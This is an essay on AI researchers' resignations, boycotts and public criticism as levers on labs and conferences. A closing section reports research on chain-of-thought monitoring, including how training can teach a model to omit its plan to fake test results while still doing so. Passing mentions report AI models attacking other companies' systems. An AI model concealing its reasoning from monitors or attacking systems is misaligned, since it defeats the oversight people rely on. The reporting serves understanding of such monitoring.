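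Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up that equity made his resignation a costly signal and answered the suspicion that he was advertising the power of Anthropic's models. He also publicly criticised OpenAI while still owning equity in it. OpenAI's 2024 reversal was supposed to allow this, and his case suggests that the concession has lasted more than two years.

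He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was predicting that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, whereas Leike's warning described things that had already happened to his team.

Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said the company was not clearly on track to have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were. Such estimates are personal judgements and weren't new. Nolan noted that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction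 or a similarly severe outcome.

According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. The blogger attributed the difference to the colleagues who confirmed the warning. That is plausible, because an employer can discount one departing employee as disgruntled much more easily than its own head of alignment science. But OpenAI's models had also broken into another company's systems that July, which gave the public more reason to listen than in 2024. The Wall Street Journal also helped by publishing an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted.

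It's less clear what he wanted companies to do. Forlini (2026) criticized him in Fortune for not saying how people should respond. This is slightly unfair, since one of his posts said a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). But no single company could impose a general ban, and he did not set a condition that Anthropic could meet.

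### What Anthropic changed

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The day after the essay was published, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

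Coxon's resignation may not explain why Amodei changed his mind, despite the timing. Amodei gave two other reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had also worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on several reviews over the previous year. On 18 September, Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Two large companies are unlikely to have agreed on such a deal from scratch in ten days, so at least part of the plan probably existed before Coxon resigned.

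He may still have affected its timing. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public as early as October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and a widely read accusation of recklessness threatened its reputation with investors as well as recruits. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described a media storm around the company that week, but also a run of alarming incidents that had already worried politicians.

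Anthropic has kept much of its promise. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. By then Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so it had a second reason to follow through.

The public has learned less from this access than METR has. Amodei had said that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, a question close to the centre of Coxon's warning. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers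 move faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to check.

Evaluators' independence is also in question. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but even an evaluator without shares has some reason to avoid offending a company that it expects years of work from. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation or what information evaluators should see.

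Coxon had not asked for embedded evaluators, so they don't count as a concession to him. Amodei accepted much of Coxon's diagnosis but rejected his suggested remedy. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, called for legal speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

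### What lawmakers did with the warnings

Coxon also reached lawmakers. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. This may overstate his influence, since the summer's incidents had already alarmed Washington, and Senator Bernie Sanders had been drafting a bill to pause AI development before Coxon posted. By 4 December, none of the three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

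Coxon was due to testify on 5 October at a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills, alongside representatives of large AI companies. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him. The invitation gave him a formal audience he had lacked as a junior member of Anthropic's staff. But a city council has no authority over most of what worried him, such as how fast companies in California train their models.

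Testimony can be slow to lead to legislation. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed "Right to Warn", told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. Senators could hardly have obtained such specific information from outside the company, yet two years later Congress was still debating its first law on frontier AI safety.

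### Should a worried researcher stay or leave?

Amodei makes the most developed case for working inside the companies that build dangerous technology. He argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, so careful builders can reduce it, and that good practices spread because companies compete for staff. He asks recruits to tell the employers they rejected which Anthropic practices attracted them. "Almost without fail", he writes, those employers then become more interested in the practice. The argument serves Amodei's interests because it justifies his company, but it describes a real form of peer pressure.

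Kokotajlo thinks this reasoning lets companies put off acting on their good intentions indefinitely. In the interviews that 不懂经 summarised, he called it a moral debt, in which a company gains power by advancing a technology it considers dangerous and promises to use that power well later. He also said OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to objections, agreeing with them and then doing nothing.

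Employees who try to change AI companies from the inside have had mixed results. Those who stayed at OpenAI probably helped persuade Greg Brockman not to make his second political donation, and no one who left can point to a comparable effect on company strategy. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led work on its framework for handling severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. But after resigning, he wrote that he and his colleagues had moved from one release to the next with little time to consider fundamental changes. His position gave him a great deal of influence over each report but apparently much less over the pace of releases.

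People who stay also know more. A former employee's information starts to go out of date on the last day of work, and Coxon had only four months' experience of Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks could speak about the company's current plans for controlling its models. Yet they made these particular statements because Coxon had resigned, and what they said made his resignation more credible.

Leaving can also make a critic more independent. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He argued that companies shouldn't audit themselves. An employee can make that argument too, but can't offer to audit their employer independently.

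The effect of replacing someone who resigns depends on their job. If a safety researcher stops five dangerous shortcuts a year and a less careful successor would stop three, resigning lets two more through each year. If a pretraining researcher resigns and the successor does 95% as much work, the company loses only a twentieth of one person's output, which does little to slow it unless many others leave too. That is presumably why Coxon asked his colleagues to reconsider their own work.

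After Leike left OpenAI, the fear that a less careful person would replace him was only partly borne out. The company put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of its alignment research, and he cared enough about the subject that he left for Anthropic that August, less than three months later, to concentrate on it.

Leike had also joined Anthropic, two weeks after resigning. This made his resignation less of a sacrifice but more of a competitive threat, because OpenAI lost two leaders of its safety research to a rival that advertised its caution. Coxon had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but when he then left Anthropic, he didn't name a more careful company that other researchers should join.

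## What happens when researchers refuse to collaborate, review or take funding?

Researchers can put pressure on an organisation they have never worked for by refusing to help it. In April 2018, about 50 researchers refused to collaborate with a South Korean university, and within a week it ruled out developing certain autonomous weapons. That same spring, some 3,000 refused to write for a new journal, which launched anyway and did well. The number of people refusing therefore predicts very little about whether a refusal will work. What the institution needs from them, and whether it can get it elsewhere, matters more.

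### What a boycott takes away

People who never belonged to an institution can still boycott it by withholding their labour, papers, students, money or good name. A university that loses visiting researchers and joint projects can still teach and pay its staff, but an academic conference depends almost entirely on what researchers contribute. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290. At three reviews per paper, volunteers would have had to write almost 65,000 reviews.

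Refusing to review disrupts a conference more if the boycotters keep submitting papers, though most of the extra work then falls on colleagues who had no part in the decision. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers, requires three reviews of each and has 15,000 reviewers, so each writes four. If 30% of the reviewers refuse but keep submitting papers, the others must write nearly six each, and the schedule may collapse. If the boycott also removes 30% of the papers, the workload returns to four reviews each, and the conference still works, though it is smaller and less prestigious.

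Refusing funding differs from the other refusals because the funder keeps the money and can offer it to another applicant. The refusal hurts the funder only if the funder wanted that particular person's skill, or wanted to be able to say that such a person was taking part.

### The pledge against "Star Wars"

Both considerations mattered in the largest refusal of funding by American scientists in the 1980s. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed defending the United States against Soviet nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon offered grants to universities. In the summer of 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept" its money. Signatories called the programme ill-conceived and dangerous, and argued that no such system could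 reliably protect the population.

By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed the pledge to refuse the funding. More than half were professors, and the signers included 15 Nobel laureates and 57% of the faculty in the 20 top-ranked physics departments. Computer scientists signed too, and some had more to lose. Someone who worked on parallel computing or lasers might be turning down the easiest grant available, while a physicist who studied distant galaxies probably had no use for the money anyway.

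The programme wanted the universities' prestige. James Ionson, who ran its office for innovative research, said openly that he could sell a project at a place like MIT to Congress. MIT's president, Paul Gray, complained in 1985 that officials were using universities as political instruments to obtain an endorsement the universities had not given. The pledge made that endorsement harder to claim but affected the research much less, since most of the money went to defence contractors and government laboratories, and Ionson's office still received thousands of applications from academics.

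The effect on the budget is harder to judge. For 1987 the administration requested about $4.8 billion for the Defense Department's part of the programme. Congress approved about $3.2 billion, a third less than the request but more than the year before. Opponents could reasonably argue that the pledge had made it easier for sceptical members of Congress to approve less than the request. But Congress had also just passed a law to reduce the deficit, and many members had their own doubts about the technology and its effect on arms control. The government did not end the programme in its original form until 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

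### David Parnas and the software

David Parnas, a specialist in software engineering, objected on narrower grounds. He had long advised the US Navy and had no general objection to military work. In 1985 he joined a panel, at $1,000 a day, to advise the programme on the computing it would need to manage a battle. He resigned that June, soon after the panel's first meeting, and sent eight short essays explaining why he thought nobody could ever trust the software.

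He argued that the programmers would have to write the software without knowing exactly what the enemy's weapons and decoys would look like. They could never test it under realistic conditions short of a nuclear attack. Large programs always contain errors, which engineers normally find and fix once the programs are in use, but a missile attack would be over before anyone could correct them. A government that couldn't trust its defence would have to keep the nuclear missiles that the defence was meant to make unnecessary.

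The rest of the panel disagreed. In their December 1985 report, they concluded that the computing was feasible if the designers split the system into parts that could work fairly independently. They also criticised the contractors for designing the weapons first and leaving the software until later. Parnas had given his critics something they could check, which a signature on a pledge does not do. He did not stop the programme, but he probably helped to make software a central question in the debate about it.

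Parnas also had trouble with colleagues who agreed with him in private but took the money anyway. In a 1987 essay he recalled their reasons, including that the government would spend the money regardless and that computer science might as well benefit. This reasoning is hard to fault in any individual case, but it can let a funder assemble a respectable list of grant holders from people who don't believe in the project.

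### KAIST and the 50 signatures

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university for science and technology, opened a centre for research on AI and national defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, feared that the centre would develop autonomous weapons. He organised an open letter, published in early April, whose signers promised to boycott every part of KAIST. They would not visit, host its researchers or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

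Belfield counted 50 signatories, who came from almost 30 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so KAIST stood to lose contact with some of the best-known people in the field. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons and would not do research contrary to human dignity. Walsh and the other signers called off the boycott within a week of announcing it.

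If Shin's account is right and KAIST never planned to build these weapons, the promise required it to give up nothing, and the dispute was partly a misunderstanding. But the signers wrote in their letter that they had already asked for an assurance and not received one, so the boycott did at least produce a written answer. KAIST has not publicly withdrawn this modest concession, but the agreement gave outsiders no right to inspect the centre, and "meaningful human control" is loose enough to permit a good deal of weapons research.

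Still, the letter was unusually well designed. It named one person who could end the boycott and the one statement he would have to make. Shin could make it without closing the centre or admitting that he had done anything wrong.

### A journal that didn't need the boycotters

The publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence* in late 2017 as a subscription journal. In the spring of 2018 Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, posted a statement whose signers pledged not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. They saw no place in machine learning for journals that charged readers or authors, and called the new journal a step backwards. More than 3,000 people eventually signed.

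The researchers who refused in 2018 had good reason to think that refusal could work. In 2001 about 40 editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned from its board over access and supported the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which was free to read online and became one of the main journals in the field. But those editors were moving their work to a replacement they controlled, while the researchers in 2018 kept using free journals and conferences that already existed.

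Springer Nature replied that spreading the expense among many readers was fairer than charging a few authors, and that authors could post early versions of their papers online for free. The journal published its first issue in January 2019 and soon became one of the most cited in AI. A selective monthly journal needs only a few dozen research papers a year. Many suitable authors worked in medicine, robotics or biology, where subscription journals were normal and a paper under the Nature name could help a career. The journal might have found enough authors even if every machine learning specialist had boycotted it.

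From 2021, authors could pay the publisher up to €9,500 to make a paper free to read. Pressure from research funders across Europe explains this change better than the petition does, since the signers had objected to author fees too. Machine learning researchers still publish most of their important work where anyone can read it, so the signers did avoid the outcome they feared most. But that was already the custom, and it might have survived without a petition.

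### Turning down Google's money

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, said that the company had fired her. Google said she had resigned. The dispute began when managers told her to withdraw a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others, or to take the names of Google's employees off it. The paper, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned that large language models used a lot of energy and could absorb and spread the prejudices in their training text.

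Gebru responded with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if it refused. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies that the company's diversity work was achieving nothing. A manager replied that Google was accepting her resignation immediately and that parts of her email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

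Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although the process required two weeks, and that it overlooked recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team responded that reviewers had approved many other papers at equally short notice. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) then accepted the paper after its own review. The acceptance counts against the claim that the work was too weak to publish, but it doesn't settle whether Gebru's conditional letter was a resignation.

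Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 other people signed a petition asking the company to explain the decision and commit to research integrity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for leading some employees to question their place at Google and promised a review. In February 2021 the company announced new procedures for sensitive departures, linked senior managers' pay to diversity goals and promised clearer rules for reviewing research papers. It did not publish the findings of its inquiry or offer to reinstate Gebru. That month it also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

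Most of the refusals of funding came later. In March FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Canada, declined a $60,000 research award. Two roboticists withdrew from a workshop Google was organising. In May the groups Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, which support under-represented researchers, said they would stop taking Google's funding. These refusals can't have caused the changes Google had announced in February, but the December petition may have contributed to them, along with bad publicity and the anger of Google's own staff.

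Stark gave up money that a young professor could have used, but the returned grant made no difference to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $183 billion in 2020. Google could lose its reputation among researchers who study the harms of AI, and perhaps some future recruits, but the people refusing had not agreed on a demand that, if met, would end their refusal. A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, so that researchers could study AI without depending on the companies that sell it.

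### NeurIPS and the wrong list

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS released a handbook for people submitting and reviewing papers. In it, NeurIPS claimed that US law required the conference to reject submissions from sanctioned institutions, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covered more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology*. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies the policy effectively banned.

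Baptista, reporting for Reuters, described the new rule as an expansion. NeurIPS had previously excluded only those on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the US government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. Hundreds of Chinese companies and universities are on other US trade blacklists, which impose different and usually narrower restrictions.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computer scientists, replied two days later with a statement, reproduced in Zhan (2026), *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*. The CCF accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and told it to restore equal rights to every institution. It called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for the conference and submitting to it. The CCF said that if NeurIPS did not correct the mistake promptly, it would remove the conference from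 its recommended list, which Chinese universities use to decide promotions.

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated body, went further and ended its funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. Its *Statement* (2026) redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 would also not count as representative achievements in applications for CAST's own projects, though CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society had assessed it.

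NeurIPS reversed the rule later the same day. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said that it had linked to the wrong tool because of a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and that "the responsibility for that error is ours". It corrected the link and rewrote the text. The current rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, still turns away Specially Designated Nationals and anyone affiliated with them, on the ground that peer review, editing and publishing are services that US law forbids it to provide to them. It accepts everyone whom the government classes as "Non-SDN". (The page attributes the list to the State Department, although the office that keeps it belongs to the Treasury, so the foundation's grasp of the subject may still be imperfect.)

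NeurIPS therefore conceded most of what the CCF had asked for, but did not grant every institution equal rights. The concession was easy to make because it restored the conference's earlier practice, which NeurIPS described as consistent with that of the two largest professional societies in computing and electrical engineering, the ACM and the IEEE. The IEEE had faced a similar dispute in 2019, when it barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. The CCF suspended relations with one of the IEEE's societies, and the IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after US officials had clarified the law.

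The reversal could have happened without a boycott if the rule was an honest mistake, since lawyers who noticed the wrong link would have advised NeurIPS to change it. But the foundation had published the rule without noticing the error and thanked the community for pointing it out, so protest probably determined how quickly it acted. CAST's announcement came only hours before the apology, so the CCF's appeal and individual researchers' complaints may already have largely persuaded the foundation to act.

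The timing was also awkward for the conference, which was still recruiting people to run its reviews. At least six scholars publicly declined to serve as area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. The conference could easily replace six people, but not the authors and reviewers who might have followed them. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cited an analysis showing that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and that Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

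CAST's part in the dispute was only partly peer pressure. It had no authority over NeurIPS, but it controlled its own grants and used them to make free-riding on the boycott less tempting for Chinese researchers. A paper submitted in spite of the boycott was worth less to anyone who wanted CAST's funding. Penalties like these help sustain a boycott, but they also make it harder to know how many of the participants believed in it.

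A researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China in April that deciding whether to submit was difficult because his collaborators came from different regions and companies and had different priorities. A former area chair said many colleagues would stay away for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" and damaging their careers.

Some evidence suggests that official rankings influence Chinese researchers less than the CCF might hope. The CCF had lowered another AI conference, IJCAI, from its A category to B. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reported that researchers in China still sent it more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of the total. Demotion is milder than removal from the list, though, and IJCAI had not offended national pride.

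The sanctions continued after the apology. In April CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS papers, and The Wire China reported that it and other national bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese conferences to discuss making them more competitive. Some participation also continued. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) listed Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, among the invited speakers for the December conference in Sydney. It called him the first scholar working at a university or research institute in mainland China to give an invited talk in the main venue, though one prominent invitation is not evidence of how many less prominent people stayed at home.

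KAIST's critics said in advance what would end their boycott, and they ended it when those conditions were met. CAST continued its penalties after NeurIPS corrected the rule, perhaps because it wanted to strengthen Chinese conferences regardless of the dispute. Another conference in the same position might see less to gain from apologising.

### Why 50 people achieved more than 6,500

| Case | What the boycotters wanted | Who took part | What happened |
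|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–86 | To deny the programme academic support and discredit it | About 6,500 signers | The programme continued, with less money than the administration requested |
| KAIST, 2018 | A promise not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | About 50 signers | A written assurance within a week |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2018 | No new journal that charged readers or authors | More than 3,000 signers | The journal launched in January 2019 |
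| Google, 2021 | No single agreed demand | One conference, three groups and a few individuals | No further concession |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Equal submission rights for all institutions | Two national bodies and at least six prospective area chairs | The earlier, narrower rule returned after four days |

The size of the concession demanded fits these outcomes best. KAIST only had to promise not to do something it said it had never planned, and NeurIPS only had to go back to its old rule. Springer Nature would have had to abandon a journal or find another way to pay for it, and the Reagan administration would have had to give up one of the president's favourite projects.

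Having a single target helped KAIST's critics, because one university president could settle the matter. It didn't help the opponents of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, who also had a clear demand, a strong shared identity from almost two decades of building free journals, and 60 times as many people as KAIST's critics. They didn't control the supply of papers. The physicists of 1985 had the same weakness, since contractors were willing to do the work they refused.

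The NeurIPS dispute fits poorly with the idea that boycotters need a common professional identity. The call to refuse appealed to Chinese scientists' national identity, and it divided them from foreign colleagues in the same field, including some of their co-authors. It still worked quickly, because Chinese scientists supplied a large share of what the conference needed and NeurIPS could meet most of their demand by changing a link and a few sentences.

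## Can public criticism by peers stop a paper or shape how a model is released?

Researchers can criticise a paper or a model publicly, without withholding anything from the people behind it, and hope that embarrassment or a good argument will change someone's mind. In 2020 more than 2,000 people signed a letter against a paper on predicting criminality from faces, but the publisher had already rejected it. A Belgian geneticist who spent years complaining to journals about one kind of study achieved far more. Criticism of AI models usually comes after release, so at best it affects the next release. Companies share a few informal rules about how they build models, but outsiders often can't tell when a company breaks them.

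### The paper on criminal faces

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that some of its researchers had built software to predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal. The university claimed that the software was 80% accurate and had no racial bias. The announcement attracted so much criticism that the university soon removed it. Hao reports in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* that a paper on the software was due to appear in a Springer Nature book series.

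In late June, a group called the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter asking the publisher, Springer Nature, to drop the paper and condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. The group also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies. The letter had over 1,000 signatures when VentureBeat covered it, over 1,500 according to iTnews' *Scientists want 'Minority Report' pre-crime face recognition AI stopped*, and eventually more than 2,000.

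Their main argument was that no amount of data could fix such a system because "the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased" (quoted by Legal IT Insider). Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offenders, but the police arrest 40 in one and 10 in the other. Software that learns from the arrest records will treat faces from the first neighbourhood as four times as suspicious. If its makers test it on the same kind of records, it will look accurate.

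Springer Nature replied that it had never accepted the paper. The series editor had rejected it on 16 June, after peer review, and told the researchers on 22 June. The editor made that decision about a week before the letter appeared, so the letter can't explain it. The criticism in May might explain it, since the reviewers or the editor could easily have seen it, but they may also have found the paper's faults themselves. The publisher didn't address the other two demands in its reply. The letter won no clear concession, though it may have warned other editors what to expect from such a paper.

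Researchers can also reach readers in other ways if a paper is rejected. In 2016, two researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University simply posted a similar study online.

### Yves Moreau's list

Yves Moreau, a computational geneticist at the Catholic University of Leuven, objected to studies that used DNA from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. Many of the studies had co-authors in the Chinese police, and people living under heavy policing may not feel able to refuse a blood sample. Retraction Watch (2020) reported that he had a dossier of about 80 papers by August 2020.

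Editors acted slowly. Springer Nature journals retracted two papers in August and September 2021 and a third that December, two years after Moreau began pressing publishers (The Intercept, 2021). In March 2021 he complained to the editor of *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, a Wiley journal (The Independent). Eight members of its editorial board later resigned (Radio Free Asia, *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend*). In February 2024, almost three years after the complaint, the journal retracted 18 papers (California Insider, *Due to Ethics Concerns, US Journal Retracts 18 Genetics Studies*).

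Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent* credited Moreau's work with 30 retractions since 2019 and reported that 96 forensic genetics articles were in question. Some editors had become quicker. Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal* described a case that took four months instead of two years. Lewis (2024) reported for Nature, in *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted*, that critics still thought the process was too slow.

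Moreau had an advantage over the people who signed the Harrisburg letter because journals already required informed consent and approval by an ethics committee. He only had to persuade editors to check whether studies had met those requirements. In one case described by Retraction Watch, the corresponding author admitted that the study never had the approval stated in the paper. The letter's signatories were asking Springer Nature to adopt a new principle about a whole field of research, which an editor can't settle by asking for a document.

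One publisher saw no merit in boycotting all research from a country and preferred to judge each paper separately, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. Judging papers separately protects researchers who obtained proper consent, but it requires somebody to build a case against every paper, and few scientists will spend years doing that for no professional reward. Even if a complaint succeeds, a retraction doesn't oblige the police to delete anyone's DNA profile.

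### Holding back GPT-2

Critics of a model's release may want its makers to publish more. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company worried that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so it released only a version less than a tenth the size. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of preventing others from checking its work. Some thought the caution was useful practice for models that really would be dangerous.

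Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that June that he had built a replica of the full GPT-2 model and would publish it on 1 July. He changed his mind after people at OpenAI and elsewhere talked to him privately. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he was persuaded by the argument that a laboratory might one day need to hold back something worse, and that this would be much harder if outsiders always rushed to undercut it. Tests also suggested that his replica was considerably weaker than the original, so he was giving up less by withholding it than he had first thought.

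As a result, the public waited about seven weeks longer for a replica. In late August two graduate students at Brown University released one, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had wanted a full release from the start, but OpenAI had always described the restriction as temporary, and withholding the model would have protected little once a replica was online.

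Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built and published open language models. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained one of them further on more than 100 million posts from a notoriously racist section of the forum 4chan. He called the result GPT-4chan, used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the forum without telling the users, and put the model online for anyone to download.

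Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote a statement condemning what Kilcher had done, and several hundred researchers signed it. They accepted that there can be good reasons to build a toxic model, such as improving the filters that detect abuse. They objected that Kilcher had released his model on unsuspecting people with no such purpose and no safeguards. Kilcher answered that nobody had pointed to any actual harm.

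Hugging Face, which hosted the model, had already blocked downloads when the statement appeared, though more than a thousand people had downloaded it by then. The company could restrict access because it controlled the website. The signers could only damage Kilcher's reputation, and he depended more on his YouTube audience than on an academic department.

A student can no longer reproduce a frontier model with borrowed computing power, and the companies with the strongest models mostly sell access without handing over the models themselves. The kind of private persuasion that worked on Leahy is therefore useful in fewer cases. In the summer of 2026, the US government, not other researchers, made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Peers can still insist that companies explain how they tested a model before releasing it.

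### The missing system card for Grok 4

By 2025, leading companies usually released important models with a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 without one on 9 July 2025, and Willison noticed the omission within days.

Researchers at two rivals then criticised xAI by name. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). Boaz Barak of OpenAI listed other companies that published such reports, including DeepSeek in China, as Futurism reported. He also thought Grok's new "companion mode" would make people more emotionally dependent on chatbots.

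Barak and Marks both worked for competitors of xAI. Tech.az noted that OpenAI and Google had sometimes published safety reports late, and a safety index cited by Fortune found that no major company was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced AI. Still, publishing a report late is different from not publishing one, and Barak and Marks were asking xAI to do something their employers normally did.

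xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The card was short, but it gave results on harmful requests, on honesty and on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. This was a concession to the researchers' main demand, though they weren't the only people making it. On 31 July xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to report on their models to the EU's AI Office. Having prepared those results for a regulator, it would have found a public version fairly cheap.

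The company also published cards for some later models. After SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, however, the merged business released Grok 4.5 without a model card on 9 July, exactly a year after the Grok 4 launch, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. This was less than eleven months after the first card, so the change of practice fails the twelve-month test. Researchers at other companies had embarrassed xAI once, but nothing obliged it to publish a card for the next model.

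### Keeping the chain of thought readable

Companies have a stronger shared interest in another informal rule. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can read it and may catch a model planning to cheat. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only what a model does.

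In July 2025 about 40 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint position paper on keeping models' written reasoning useful for monitoring. The group included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several non-profits. They described such monitoring as imperfect and fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

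A developer can damage it in two main ways. One is to reward or penalise the model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought. A model penalised for writing "I will fake the test results" may learn to omit the sentence and still fake the results. The other is to use a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

The paper had some effect on what companies wrote. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability in their system cards. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, endorsed chain of thought monitoring as one layer of defence in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but added that it works best against harms that take complex reasoning to carry out. Many of the paper's authors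 worked at these companies and might have pushed for the same things without it, so the paper may have recorded an existing agreement as much as it created one.

### Two companies that reported on themselves

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the chain of thought in far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6.

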